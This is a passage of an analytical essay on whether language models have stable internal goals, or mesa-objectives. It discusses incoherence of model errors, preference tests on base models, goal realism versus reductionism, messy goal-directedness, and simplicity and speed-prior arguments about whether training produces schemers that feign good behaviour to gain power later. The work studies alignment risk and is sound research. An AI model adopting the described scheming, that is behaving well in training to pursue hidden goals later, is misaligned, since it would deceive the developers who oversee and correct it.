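Whether the model uses these maps and plans is less certain. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choice of action changed only when they did this in all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. They leave the causal link between these representations and the model's actions as an open problem. Even if they had established that link, the goal came from the prompt, and another prompt could replace it.

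### Mistakes without a direction

If a model is pursuing the wrong goal, its mistakes should point the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by having models attempt the same question at least 30 times. They divide the average error into bias, which is the error of the model's average answer, and variance, which is how much its answers differ from one another:

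error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

They used several versions of this formula. With squared error and a question whose right answer is A, three models might compare like this:

| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| A 70% of the time, B 30% | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| A 70% of the time, B, C and D 10% each | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

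The model that answers A or B makes only one kind of mistake, yet the formula counts most of its error as variance. High incoherence is therefore good evidence against a goal that a model pursues on every attempt, but much weaker evidence against one that affects three attempts in ten.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all of which reason at length before answering. On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers divided attempts at the same question into shorter and longer ones, the longer ones were much more incoherent, although about equally accurate, so the tendency of harder questions to prompt longer reasoning doesn't alone explain the pattern. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 responded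 differently in nearly every sample, which would be odd for a system with a settled view about its own survival.

Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as expected.

Hägele and colleagues expect advanced systems to fail more often through something like industrial accidents than through consistent pursuit of a bad goal. Their results support this for tasks with clear right answers. They acknowledge that their tasks were ones where developers had not meaningfully rewarded the wrong thing. They worry that consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve if developers did reward the wrong thing.

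"The Hot Mess of AI" states that language models are not optimizers before reinforcement learning, but its main experiments include no base model, so they can't confirm this. In the closest test, small networks were trained by next-token prediction on records of a program finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each network then had to continue from its own previous steps. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

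Training a network only to predict can therefore produce behaviour that moves toward a target. But every record in this training data came from a program with the same aim, while ordinary pretraining text comes from people with many different aims. Hägele and colleagues compare their setup to training a mesa-optimizer, but the program they copied calculates each step from a formula without comparing alternatives, so a network could learn the formula without ever searching.

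### What a base model's even odds rule out

The coin-flip result for the base model of Sonnet 4.5 means that the test found no preference. This is evidence against a strong preference for harmless tasks that affects whatever the model writes, because a model with that preference should have favoured those tasks, as Sonnet 4.5 did. Marks and colleagues chose the ten tasks from Sonnet 4.5's preferences, so the base model might have had different ones. But its odds should then have leaned one way for some pairs and the other way for others, and they were typically close to even.

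Pretraining also rewards even odds if coins in the training text land fairly. But a network that gives one side a probability of 0.6 has an average loss only 0.03 bits higher than it would with even odds, so a weak preference could persist more easily than a strong one. A coin flip in a chat message might also fail to reveal an aim that appears only in situations unlike the training text.

The base model must also have understood which task each result led to. If it didn't connect heads with the dice problem, a preference about dice couldn't have affected its answer. Experimenters could check this by supplying the result themselves and seeing whether the model goes on to the right task. They also can't infer anything from even odds about the goals of the characters that the same network can write.

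A preference in a base model would also be hard to interpret. Marks and colleagues note that the pretraining text of later chatbots includes information about earlier ones. A new base model might favour the harmless task because it was trained on many assistant transcripts and predicts that the conversation will continue like one. Before attributing the preference to the network, researchers would need to find it in text that has nothing to do with chatbots, such as match reports, weather records and novels.

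Researchers could plant a preference in a model to learn how small a preference the test can detect. They could continue pretraining a copy of a base model on invented documents in which chance events slightly favour one outcome, such as rain over sunshine, then test the copy without telling the analysts what to look for. If the analysts missed a preference planted with documents that favoured one outcome 60% of the time, their failure to find one in the original model would mean little. If they could reliably detect preferences planted at 55%, a null result would put an upper limit on how strongly the original model favours any outcome of the kind they tested.

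## Whether a goal is a part of the system or a description of it

Even if a test found a stable preference in a network, researchers could still disagree about whether the network contains a goal that causes its behaviour, or whether "goal" is only a convenient name for a pattern in that behaviour. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, call the first view goal realism and the second goal reductionism, and argue for reductionism.

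Goal realism is the view that a goal is a component that explains what the rest of the system does, much as the address typed into a satnav explains the turns it recommends. According to goal reductionism, an AI learns many heuristics that different contexts trigger, and people may or may not describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal. The AI might also come to describe itself as having goals, but Belrose and Pope hold that it would do so only after the behaviour had developed. They count Dennett as a reductionist, and he thought that the patterns we call goals were real, so a reductionist doesn't have to call goals fictions.

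Belrose and Pope mainly attack arguments that predict an AI's goal by counting the goals it could have. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests that such reasoning should apply only to quantities that explain the others. Goals might qualify if realism, the view that a goal is a part of the system, were true. Belrose later called their attack on realism "an argument in the alternative", needed only against people who still accept some reasoning of this kind. The attack deserves attention anyway, because it applies to any claim about a model's mesa-objective.

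### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope imagine a program that plans a hospital's operations. A language model writes N plans, a classifier estimates how likely each one is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the program picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The program searches through options using a criterion stored inside it, so it meets the 2019 definition of an optimizer. Belrose and Pope argue that "minimize the chance of a lawsuit" still poorly describes what the whole system does.

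Their first reason is that the result depends on which plans the language model tends to write as well as on the classifier. The classifier only shifts the odds among those plans, as new evidence shifts the odds among hypotheses. A very large N gives the scores more influence, but the classifier was trained on past plans and the lawsuits that followed them, so it gives its lowest scores to text with exaggerated signs of caution. The program might select a plan in which staff clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate. It wouldn't select one that blackmails the administrators into cancelling all surgery, because replacing the blackmail with more cleaning and checking would lower the score further.

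Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand of the language model's plans is to clean forever, and that this plan gets the lowest score. The program then picks it about 1% of the time when N is 10, 63% of the time when N is 1,000, and almost always when N is 10,000. If one plan in a billion involves blackmail, such a plan turns up in only about one run in 100,000 even when N is 10,000, and in those runs the program usually picks the cleaning plan instead.

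Belrose and Pope conclude that a search for a simple inner objective, however extensive, can fail to produce a system that coherently pursues that objective. They consider it misleading to call the classifier's output an "objective" because the word encourages people to imagine a system that wants something.

The example shows that a criterion's label can mislead, like the variable name "my_utility" in Filan's maze program, but not that the criterion is irrelevant. When N is 10,000, "it picks whatever the classifier scores lowest" predicts the output very well, including the absurd cleaning plan. Someone who had only watched the program with N at 10 would have seen mostly ordinary plans and had little reason to expect trouble. An investigator has to know about the component inside the program to foresee the failure.

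In a footnote to the essay, Belrose and Pope consider the objection that a real learned optimizer wouldn't just draw plans at random and keep the best. They answer that any internal search uses scores to favour some computations over others, and that any further biases in the method would only widen the gap between the score and the system's behaviour. Chess programs are a counterexample, because they also select by score, yet "it is trying to win" describes their play very well. A chess program can work out exactly which position each line of play leads to, and its score remains a fairly good guide to winning in the positions it finds. The hospital classifier responds to how a plan reads, not to what would happen if the staff carried it out. Whether an inner criterion leads to coherent pursuit of an outcome therefore depends largely on how closely the score tracks that outcome among the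 unusual options a search finds.

Belrose and Pope ask why scorers that emerge inside a network should behave differently from deliberately trained classifiers, whose most extreme-scoring inputs look nothing like competent plans. The question has no good answer yet for language models, because the experiments on planning found no lasting scorer to examine.

### Fodor's frog

The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked what a frog is snapping at when it snaps at a fly. Where small black dots are usually flies, a frog that aims at black dots catches as many flies as a frog that aims at flies, so natural selection can't favour one over the other. More varied surroundings don't help, since someone can always think of another target that fits just as well. Fodor was sure there was a fact about what the frog aims at, and he concluded that the theory of natural selection was at fault because it couldn't account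 for that fact.

Belrose and Pope follow the philosopher Alex Rosenberg in rejecting Fodor's assumption that the frog has an inner goal with an exact content, because they say physical representations are always fuzzy. They see the same mistake in the worry that training will give an AI a mere proxy for the intended goal. They argue that evolution and gradient descent only have to produce systems that behave well "in all scenarios they are likely to encounter", and that such systems are aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice.

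Which goal we attribute to a system can depend on which scenarios count as likely. A frog in a laboratory may meet black pellets, which its ancestors never saw, and in that case "it aims at flies" and "it aims at black dots" predict different behaviour. Commenters on the essay raised the same difficulty about people. Evolution selected humans to reproduce, but one commenter pointed out that South Korea's birth rate had fallen to 0.78 children per woman.

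Training can sometimes settle an ambiguity of this kind with a small change to the training data. Langosco and colleagues stopped their CoinRun agent from going right regardless of the coin by moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training levels. This supports Belrose and Pope's optimism where developers can foresee situations and include them in training, but it doesn't help with situations that nobody thought to include.

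The frog example is also a weak argument against treating goals as components, because a component can be real even if its content is vague. A biologist who examined the frog's eye and brain might find that any small dark moving shape sets off the snap. That finding would let the biologist predict what the frog does with pellets, even though it wouldn't reveal a precise concept of "fly" or "dot". Fodor's puzzle is a problem for realists who insist on exact contents, but a realist who claims only that some part of the frog drives the behaviour can accept everything Rosenberg says about fuzziness.

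### Whether behaviour is more basic than goals

Belrose and Pope offer a more abstract argument in another footnote. They say an agent's goal can't change without changing what the agent would do in some possible situation, since otherwise the change would have no practical consequences. Philosophers would say that goals supervene on behaviour, and they usually take this as a sign that behaviour is more basic. Belrose and Pope admit that the argument isn't conclusive, since someone could try to reduce goals directly to brain states. They doubt this would work, because a change in a person's circumstances might change the person's goals without changing the brain.

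A chess program's scoring rule supervenes on its moves, since any change to the rule that matters will change the program's move in some position. But the scores explain the moves, because the program calculates the scores first and uses them to choose a move. A language model's probabilities supervene on its weights, since they can't change in any context unless the weights do. If supervenience shows which level is more basic, then the model's mechanism is more basic than its behaviour, and a goal could be part of the mechanism.

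One commenter similarly argued that a reductionist can reduce goals to a mechanism inside a system instead of to its behaviour. The same commenter thought that Belrose and Pope's overall conclusion was probably mostly true of language models and false of humans, but that most of their arguments were too confused to be much evidence about either. A defender of reducing goals to behaviour could answer that training acts on behaviour, since reinforcement learning makes some outputs more probable and others less. But it does so by changing weights, and what the network does in an unfamiliar situation depends on how those weights work together.

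The commenter's contrast between people and language models is plausible. Someone who decides to emigrate may learn a language, save money and turn down a promotion. The decision lasts for years and explains why the person does all three. No experiment has found a state in a base model that organises the model's output this way from one document to the next.

Reductionism is useful for predicting what a base model will do. Belrose and Pope suggest looking at the goals illustrated in the training data, because a model that has learned the data well will behave in ways that fit similar goals. For a base model, these are the conflicting goals of everyone who wrote the text, as the simulator view also implies. Belrose and Pope concede that this approach doesn't show which patterns will dominate in situations unlike the training data.

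### Clean and messy goal-directedness

A system might contain real causes of goal-seeking without any one part being its goal. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls this messy goal-directedness. A system with clean goal-directedness divides into a goal slot, which holds what the system pursues, and a goal-pursuing engine, which includes its world knowledge and planning ability. Changing the contents of the slot would point the same engine at a new goal. In a messy system, goal-seeking comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations activate, and it is hard to say where the goals end and the beliefs or abilities begin.

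Carlsmith doesn't find the distinction entirely clear, since even the cleanest system is made of small computations that don't pursue anything. He links messiness to brittleness, meaning that the apparent pursuit of a goal breaks down when circumstances change a little. Messiness and brittleness are both matters of degree. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft, adapts to some kinds of variety in ways that reliably help it win, but is brittle in other ways.

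He places humans somewhere in the middle. People often do a decent job on their first attempt at a new task, which suggests a planning ability that can serve many goals. But they also grab a cookie in passing without deciding to, or stay honest on principle without working out whether honesty serves their aims.

Carlsmith expects varied environments to favour explicit reasoning about means and ends, and pressure to perform quickly in a narrow range of environments to favour local rules. A bond trader with the right instincts will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, although those instincts would mislead the trader in cryptocurrency markets. He therefore thinks AIs with roughly human ability, or even somewhat more, will plausibly remain messy to some extent. Belrose and Pope go further and doubt that training will produce a separate goal slot, because maintaining one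 takes a lot of resources.

Goals are harder to replace in a messy system, where values and abilities overlap. Carlsmith compares two equally intelligent and fit applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob is an animal rights advocate who wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or wages, but loves doing the work efficiently. Fred will probably do it better, because Bob will be gentler with the animals and distracted by horror, however hard he tries. Bob's compassion is part of his values and also affects his abilities. Giving him Fred's goal without changing his feelings and habits of attention wouldn't make him work like Fred. Similarly, if gradient descent made a small change to a messy network's goal, the network probably wouldn't immediately pursue the new goal competently.

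Most of *Scheming AIs* assumes that advanced AIs will pursue goals coherently in new situations. Carlsmith separates this assumption from the question of which goals they would have, and lists confusion about goal-directedness among the most likely ways that thinking about AI alignment might be substantially misguided. His distinction is easier to apply to a network than the choice between realism and reductionism, because an experimenter can measure how much of the network must change before it competently pursues a different goal.

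### Whether language models have desires

Tugby (2024) notes in *The property of goal-directedness* that philosophers of science became interested in goal-directedness from the 1940s onwards, partly because of the rise of cybernetic systems in industry. Language models are a harder case. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether these models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They argue that the models have internal representations of the world, but leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that desires also require.

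Part of Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence for representations comes from the board game Othello. Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves without describing the rules or the board. Probes could then identify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. A probe might pick up information that the network doesn't use, so researchers also edit the activations. The 2024 preprint of Goldstein and Levinstein's paper gives a simplified example in which one number is 1 for a black square, 0 for an empty one and −1 for a white one. If an experimenter changes the 1 to 0 and the network's predictions change as they should for an empty square, the network was probably using that number to keep track of the board.

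A state that records where the pieces are resembles a belief, but it isn't a desire, because it doesn't rank one position above another. To establish that a system has a desire, an experiment would have to edit a ranking inside it and show that the system then worked towards something else.

Two philosophical traditions disagree about what a desire requires. Interpretationists, such as Dennett and Donald Davidson, attribute beliefs and desires to any system whose complex behaviour is best explained by them, whatever is inside it, which is close to goal reductionism. Representationalists, such as Fodor and Fred Dretske, require internal states that represent something and play the right causal role, which is closer to realism. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that both accounts require a system with beliefs and desires to be disposed to act on them.

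A language model mostly acts by producing text, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why someone who lived entirely through text couldn't have desires. They cite work by Mei and colleagues on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. An earlier version of ChatGPT made more generous proposals if it had already played the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests planning, though a model imitating people who behave this way would do the same. Coding agents are more impressive, since they divide a task into steps, run tests and revise plans that fail. However, the user supplies an agent's goal, and a new session usually starts with no memory of the last one.

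Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat to attributing desires to a language model is that small changes to a prompt can greatly change what the model does. They reply that each conversation might involve a separate agent, so a model playing chess today could want to win and have no interest in the poetry it wrote yesterday. Alternatively, the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and appear unstable because it doesn't always say what it believes.

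Separate agents would fit what researchers have seen of base models, but the desires would then belong to agents that last only as long as a conversation. A stable goal of pleasing the user would belong to the model, but the claim that it has such a goal is too easy to defend, since almost any contradiction could count as a lie told to please someone. To test the claim, a researcher would have to specify in advance what each user wants to hear. Such a goal also seems more likely in an assistant than in a base model, because fine-tuning often rewards answers that people like.

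Goldstein and Levinstein expect the representationalist's version of the question to be easier to settle. Researchers have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about humans, but they can inspect everything inside a model.

### When "the mesa-objective" refers to something

For "the mesa-objective of this model" to refer to something, one thing in the network has to do the job that the phrase describes. Four tests would help to establish this:

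- Ranking: an internal state orders outcomes from better to worse, and doesn't merely record or predict them.
- Editing: changing that state to favour another outcome makes the system pursue the new outcome about as competently as the old one.
- Constancy: the same state, with the same content, does this whatever the prompt.
- Prediction: knowing the content of the state predicts behaviour in new situations better than a good description that mentions no goal.

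The ranking test rules out states like the record of the Othello board, which affect behaviour but don't rank outcomes. The editing test requires competence after the edit because changing almost any important state will change what a network does. If an experimenter reverses the scores in a chess program, the program will play skilfully to lose, forcing its opponent to checkmate it if it can. A player made of rules such as "bring your knights out early" would merely play badly if someone reversed the rules.

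The constancy test excludes a route planner because its destination changes with each request. "Do what the user asks" could be considered a single goal, even though the requests differ. It would pass the test if one state in the network held it, and if changing that state, for example to favour doing the opposite, redirected the system's behaviour across many kinds of request. Without such a state, it may still be a good summary of the behaviour.

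The prediction test is needed because other parts of a system can override a criterion, as Leela's learned priors sometimes override its look-ahead. It also stops an investigator from deciding what the state represents after seeing the behaviour.

None of the tests requires search, so a thermostat or a controller of the kind Demski describes could pass them. The thermostat's target makes some room temperatures better than others, and turning the dial from 18 to 21 degrees makes the thermostat heat the room to 21. This seems the right result for a test of whether a goal is part of a system, though a thermostat's goal is very simple. A mesa-objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense must also come from training and guide a search.

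The table applies the tests to six systems. D marks an answer that follows from how the system is built or described, E marks one based at least partly on experiment or observation, and C marks conjecture.

| System | Ranking | Editing | Constancy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No (D) | No (D) | No (D) | No (D) |
| Chess program that searches | Yes (D) | Yes (D) | Yes (D) | Yes (E) |
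| Hospital planner | Yes, it scores plans (D) | Yes, among the plans on offer (D) | Yes (D) | Yes for a low score if N is large, no for avoiding lawsuits (C) |
| Base model | Probably not (C) | Probably not (C) | No preference in one test (E) | Probably not (C) |
| Base model prompted with one character | Perhaps, for the character's aims (C) | Perhaps, within that text (C) | No (E) | Often, within that text (C) |
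| Fine-tuned assistant | Partly (E) | Unknown, perhaps partly (C) | Partly (E) | Partly (E) |

By these tests, the hospital planner has an inner objective, which is to get a low classifier score rather than to avoid lawsuits. If training had produced the same arrangement inside a network, "the mesa-objective" would refer to the score, and anyone who thought the objective was to avoid lawsuits would predict the network's behavior badly.

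Everything in the base model's row is conjecture except the even odds, which come from Marks and colleagues' coin-flip experiment. The entry on prediction is a guess, based on the fact that no proposed goal has yet beaten the rival description, "it continues text the way people do".

Andreas's experiment comes closest to an editing experiment on a base model writing as one character. Setting his small network's internal state largely determined which type of author it wrote as. Those authors differed in their beliefs rather than their aims, so the result only suggests that a similar edit might change a character's aims. Even a successful edit would show only that the character had a goal within that text, because a new prompt could bring in a character with the opposite goal.

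The assistant's row is the hardest to fill in. The rankings that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to assistants' choices could be detected in larger models' activations. They held when the questions were reworded, but not when the model was given a different character. They also predicted new choices, although the description "it answers as the Assistant character would" might predict those equally well. Retraining changed one model's answers, but it can alter a network in many places at once, so this doesn't show that a single state holds the ranking.

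A person would probably fail the editing test, since no single change would turn one person into another, yet people can still pursue a harmful plan for years. A messy AI could be dangerous in the same way. Its developers would also have no single state to inspect for its aim, or to correct if the aim were wrong.

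## What simplicity arguments assume about goals

Nobody can yet open a base model and check whether it has a goal slot, a separable part that sets what the rest of the system pursues. Some writers on AI risk therefore try to predict what training will produce by asking which network would be simplest. The argument usually runs as follows:

1. Among networks that do equally well in training, the one with the shortest description is the likeliest result.
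2. The trained network consists of a world model, a search procedure and a goal.
3. The world model and the search procedure take the same number of bits whatever the goal is.
4. Training is therefore likeliest to produce the network with the shortest goal.

According to the simplicity argument that Belrose and Pope criticise, the shortest goal may be one that nobody wanted. The argument is that an AI with almost any long-term goal would behave well in training so that it could pursue that goal later, so the goal can be very short. An AI that behaves well for its own sake needs a goal that specifies good behaviour, which takes more bits. *Conditioning Predictive Models* makes a similar argument about pretraining, that an agent with a goal other than prediction must either predict worse because of that goal or predict well only as a means of getting through training.

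In these arguments, simplicity usually means description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies something in a chosen language. Short descriptions are scarce because, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out, at most 2^k predictors can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. A common way to turn length into probability is to halve a program's weight for every extra bit, as Orseau and colleagues did when they compared agents with devices.

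### An example in bits

The conclusion of a simplicity argument depends mostly on the premise that the network contains a search procedure and a goal, as some invented numbers show. Suppose every design needs the same world model, so its length cancels out. A search procedure takes 5,000 bits, and the two candidate goals take 20 and 50 bits. If text is regular enough, a direct predictor, which calculates probabilities without ranking outcomes, might need only 1,000 bits, making it simpler than search with either goal. But search would be simpler if text were so irregular that a network without it needed 20,000 bits of heuristics.

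| Design | Bits |
|---|---|
| Search with a 20-bit goal | 5,020 |
| Search with a 50-bit goal | 5,050 |
| Direct predictor, if text is regular | 1,000 |
| Heuristics, if text is irregular | 20,000 |

If we already know that the network has a goal slot, the 20-bit goal is 2^30 (about a billion) times as likely as the 50-bit one. But if text is regular, the direct predictor is 4,020 bits shorter than search with the shorter goal, and would still be shorter if the goal took no bits. If text is irregular, search is shorter with either goal, and would be with any goal under 15,000 bits. So the size of the goal matters only if we already know on other grounds that there is one.

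The premise that the search procedure takes the same number of bits for every goal is also doubtful. In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, a section of *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith observes that comparisons between kinds of AI generally hold everything except the goal roughly constant. He suggests this may be wrong because an assistant that answers short requests can do much of its work with learned habits, while a schemer's good behaviour has to depend on a calculation that behaving well will bring it power. The schemer must also be ready to drop those habits when the calculation changes. If the machinery for this took more than 30 bits, it would cancel the advantage of the shorter goal in the example.

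Belrose and Pope answer the simplicity argument with a parody that leaves out most of the information a network needs to memorise its training data. In the parody, training should favour a network that merely memorises over one that generalises, because the memorising network can do something very simple on all other inputs, such as always giving the same answer. Real networks do generalise, so Belrose and Pope reject arguments of this form. But to store the answers to 1,000 additions of four-digit numbers, a network would need about 14 bits per answer, or 14,000 bits in total, and a rule for addition is much shorter than that. The parody therefore doesn't refute the idea that training favours short descriptions, though it does illustrate the mistake of counting the bits that a simple goal saves without counting the bits that the surrounding machinery needs.

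On the simulator view, a network-wide goal is an addition to a predictor that already works. Training would have to add the goal itself, a connection between the goal and the output, and some way to keep the goal from spoiling predictions. If the goal took 20 bits and the other two parts took 100 together, the halving rule, which halves the prior probability for each extra bit, would favour the plain predictor by 2^120 to 1.

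Adding a goal to a predictor would shorten its description only if the goal replaced something longer. A plain predictor stores a way of turning contexts into probabilities, and an agent needs one too. A defender of the simplicity argument might say that an agent that understands its training can work out that it should predict well, so the network needn't store prediction as an aim. But a plain predictor doesn't store that aim either, so leaving it out doesn't make the agent simpler than the predictor.

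*Conditioning Predictive Models* shows how a comparison can leave out designs without a goal slot. It considers nine possible internal structures and drops four, including a loose collection of heuristics, because predicting agents such as people "should require some degree of optimization". It describes each remaining structure by its "camera", the thing in the world that the model tracks, and by how the model computes its output from what it expects the camera to show. The camera counts paperclips for an agent that wants paperclips and shows the text for a pure predictor, so pure predictors stay in the comparison. But the reason for dropping heuristics supports only the claim that some part of the network performs a search, and a network could search in a few contexts and use heuristics in all the others.

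### Why compression might favour search

Hubinger and colleagues give a better reason to expect search. They argue that a mesa-optimizer is a compressed version of whatever policy it carries out, because training has to encode only how to look for good actions, not the actions themselves. They expect this compression to help most in tasks with many different details but common high-level features, such as chess, where one strategy of guided search works in every position. A network trained to label random noise would gain nothing from search, because the task has no regularities to compress.

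One example is a network that has to output a path through a single long maze. If the maze has 10,000 junctions with two ways forward at each, a list of turns takes about 10,000 bits. A general path-finding program reads the maze from its input, so it might take 1,000 bits however long the maze is. Training that selects for short programs could therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even though it was trained on only one.

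The example shows that pressure for short programs favours general procedures, but not that the procedure has to be a search. If all the walls connect and any path will do, "keep your left hand on the wall" also solves the maze, and it is shorter than a path-finder. Hubinger and colleagues' argument is strongest where no such rule exists. For text, the comparison between rules and search depends on how many of the regularities have short rules, as those of spelling and grammar do, and how many come from people's reasoning.

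People do work things out, so a network may need search to predict them. Hubinger and colleagues add that a system that can reason about optimization can probably use the same machinery to optimize. In the example, a predictor of human text would already contain the 5,000 bits for search, so a network-wide goal would add only its own 20 bits and a connection to the search. This is the most favourable version of the argument for a goal in a language model, but the goal still makes the network longer than it would be if only the characters used the search.

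*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that a good predictor has to manage its own computation. A network that predicts what will appear on a forum tomorrow can't model the whole world in equal detail, so it has to concentrate on what is relevant. The paper concludes that such a predictor will be a mesa-optimizer in some capacity. That may be right, but a network can also allocate computation by learned rules, without comparing alternative calculations. If it does compare them, it ranks them by how useful they are for the current prediction. It could do this without having any preference about what happens outside the text.

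Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason why the pressure to compress may be weaker in neural networks than in animals. Natural selection shapes a brain's detailed structure only indirectly, through a comparatively small genome that has to specify it, whereas gradient descent sets each weight directly. They think a hypothetical search for the shortest source code would plausibly find an optimizer, but say this is less clear for realistic training.

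### What a separable goal costs

The opposing argument starts with the drawbacks of keeping a goal separate. *Orthogonality is expensive* (Millidge, 2023) describes a fully separable system as a planner, a world model and a reward function, any of which a designer could replace without disturbing the others. The world model predicts the results of each action, the reward function ranks those results, and the planner picks the best action. Many trained systems instead learn a policy that goes straight from situations to actions, and a policy learned for one reward may be very poor for another.

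Designers accept this loss of flexibility because planning at every step takes an enormous amount of computation. Training can do the planning in advance and store the results, which Millidge calls amortization. A separable system must also store information that is useless for its present goal because some other goal might need it. For example, a robot that only carries post from a hospital's front door to an office needs a single route, but one that can fetch anything in the hospital needs a map of the whole building, even if people only ever ask it for the post.

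Millidge concludes that complete separation between a system's goal and the rest of the system is one end of a range and shouldn't be the default expectation. The forum version of *Orthogonality is expensive* clarifies that the argument concerns systems that can switch between arbitrary goals while running. It doesn't dispute that someone could design an AI to pursue any given goal. So the argument doesn't rule out a capable system having a bad goal, and shows only that the system may not keep its goal in a replaceable part.

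Belrose and Pope, who rely on Millidge's argument, add that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained modules. This evidence is weaker than Millidge's argument because it concerns modules that engineers impose, and a network trained as a whole may still form its own.

Language models are an awkward case for Millidge's argument. Pretraining text covers almost every subject, so the network has to learn a broad world model. It also has to predict people with very different aims. A reusable planner that accepts any character's goal could take much less space than separate rules for generals, pacifists and car dealers. Text prediction may therefore favor something like a goal slot more than most tasks do.

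But the context would fill the goal slot, with a different aim for each document. The weights would have to encode how to recognise aims but wouldn't contain a permanent choice among them. The argument that training favours the shortest goal wouldn't apply to such a network, because the prompt would supply the goal, and a longer goal wouldn't make the weights more complex.

### Search and running time

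Description length doesn't include how long a program takes to run. A short program that tries every possibility can run for centuries and still count as simple. A speed prior penalises running time as well as length. One version adds the logarithm of the number of steps to the length, so running a thousand times as long adds only about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). A harsher version adds the number of steps itself.

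Suppose that the search in the earlier example takes a million steps and the heuristics take a thousand:

| Design | Length | Length + log₂ of steps | Length + steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with a 20-bit goal | 5,020 | 5,040 | 1,005,020 |
| Heuristics | 20,000 | 20,010 | 21,000 |

Search still wins easily if we count the logarithm of the number of steps, but it loses by almost a million bits if we count the steps themselves. The claim that training favours "simple and fast" networks is therefore not very informative until we know how to weigh length against time.

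The same is true of arguments about deception. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay noted that a deceiver needs more computation than an honest system, because it must track both the truth and its false story, but thought the difference might be negligible. If deception doubled the running time, the logarithmic measure of running time would increase by only 1 bit.

A transformer passes every token through the same layers, so it saves no time by finishing early and can't take extra steps after the last layer. A network with 100 layers, each able to carry out a few sequential steps, can't run a search that needs 1,000 sequential steps before it predicts a token. It can compare many options in parallel, though, and a search shallow enough to fit within the layers takes no more time than heuristics. Access to earlier positions doesn't remove the limit, because each layer can use only what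 the layer below has computed.

Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit on depth. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, cites proofs that transformers can then run any program, given enough steps. Hubinger and colleagues expected that letting a system save and recall intermediate results would favour mesa-optimizers. In pretraining, however, a network can use intermediate steps only where a human author wrote them out. The limit therefore counts against long searches more strongly in pretraining than in reinforcement learning, where a model writes its own reasoning before answering.

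Hubinger and colleagues suggested that penalising a program's length favours mesa-optimizers and penalising its running time works against them. They combined the two ideas in what they called a "speculative conjecture" about Boolean circuits, which compute an answer using AND, OR and NOT gates. Signals pass through each gate once, so a circuit needs 1,000 copies of a step that a program would repeat 1,000 times, and the number of gates grows with running time. They conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer, presumably because a designer could always save gates by building in the results of the search.

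The conjecture is plausible when the circuit handles only a few situations. It is less convincing when the circuit must output the shortest route through any of a huge number of mazes. Storing every answer would take far more gates than laying out a search step by step, and it isn't obvious that some third method would always take fewer gates than both.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

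The simplicity argument also assumes that the shortest description of a system will divide into a part that plans and a part that specifies the goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a reason to doubt this. The paper examines how an observer could infer what people want from what they do, given that people are often irrational. In its model, a person has a reward function R, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The observer knows the person's full policy π and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce it, so that p(R) = π.

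Observation alone can't settle the matter, because for any reward there is some planner that turns it into π. An obvious remedy is to choose the pair with the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann show that three degenerate pairs are about as short as a pair can be:

- The planner ignores its reward and always outputs π, and the reward is 0 for everything.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
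- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is the negative of the previous one.

To see why, take the shortest pair that fits π. Running its planner on its reward gives π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three pairs above, so each of those is longer than the shortest pair by at most a small constant. Reversing both the planner and the reward of any pair also takes very little code and leaves the behaviour unchanged. For example, a skilled investor who wants money and a perfectly incompetent one who wants to be poor would make the same trades, and their descriptions would be about equally long.

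The reward for doing what π does resembles the self-copying rewards that Orseau and colleagues' method excludes because of their length. But Armstrong and Mindermann's reward contains the rule that generates the behaviour rather than a record of the behaviour, so it is only slightly longer than the rule, however much behaviour the rule generates.

They also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much longer than the shortest one, because it would have to specify how strong each human bias is and why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their arguments for this are qualitative, but they prove that penalising running time does not fix the simplicity rule. The planner that ignores its reward takes hardly longer to run than π, so its pair stays near the minimum under both speed measures in the table above.

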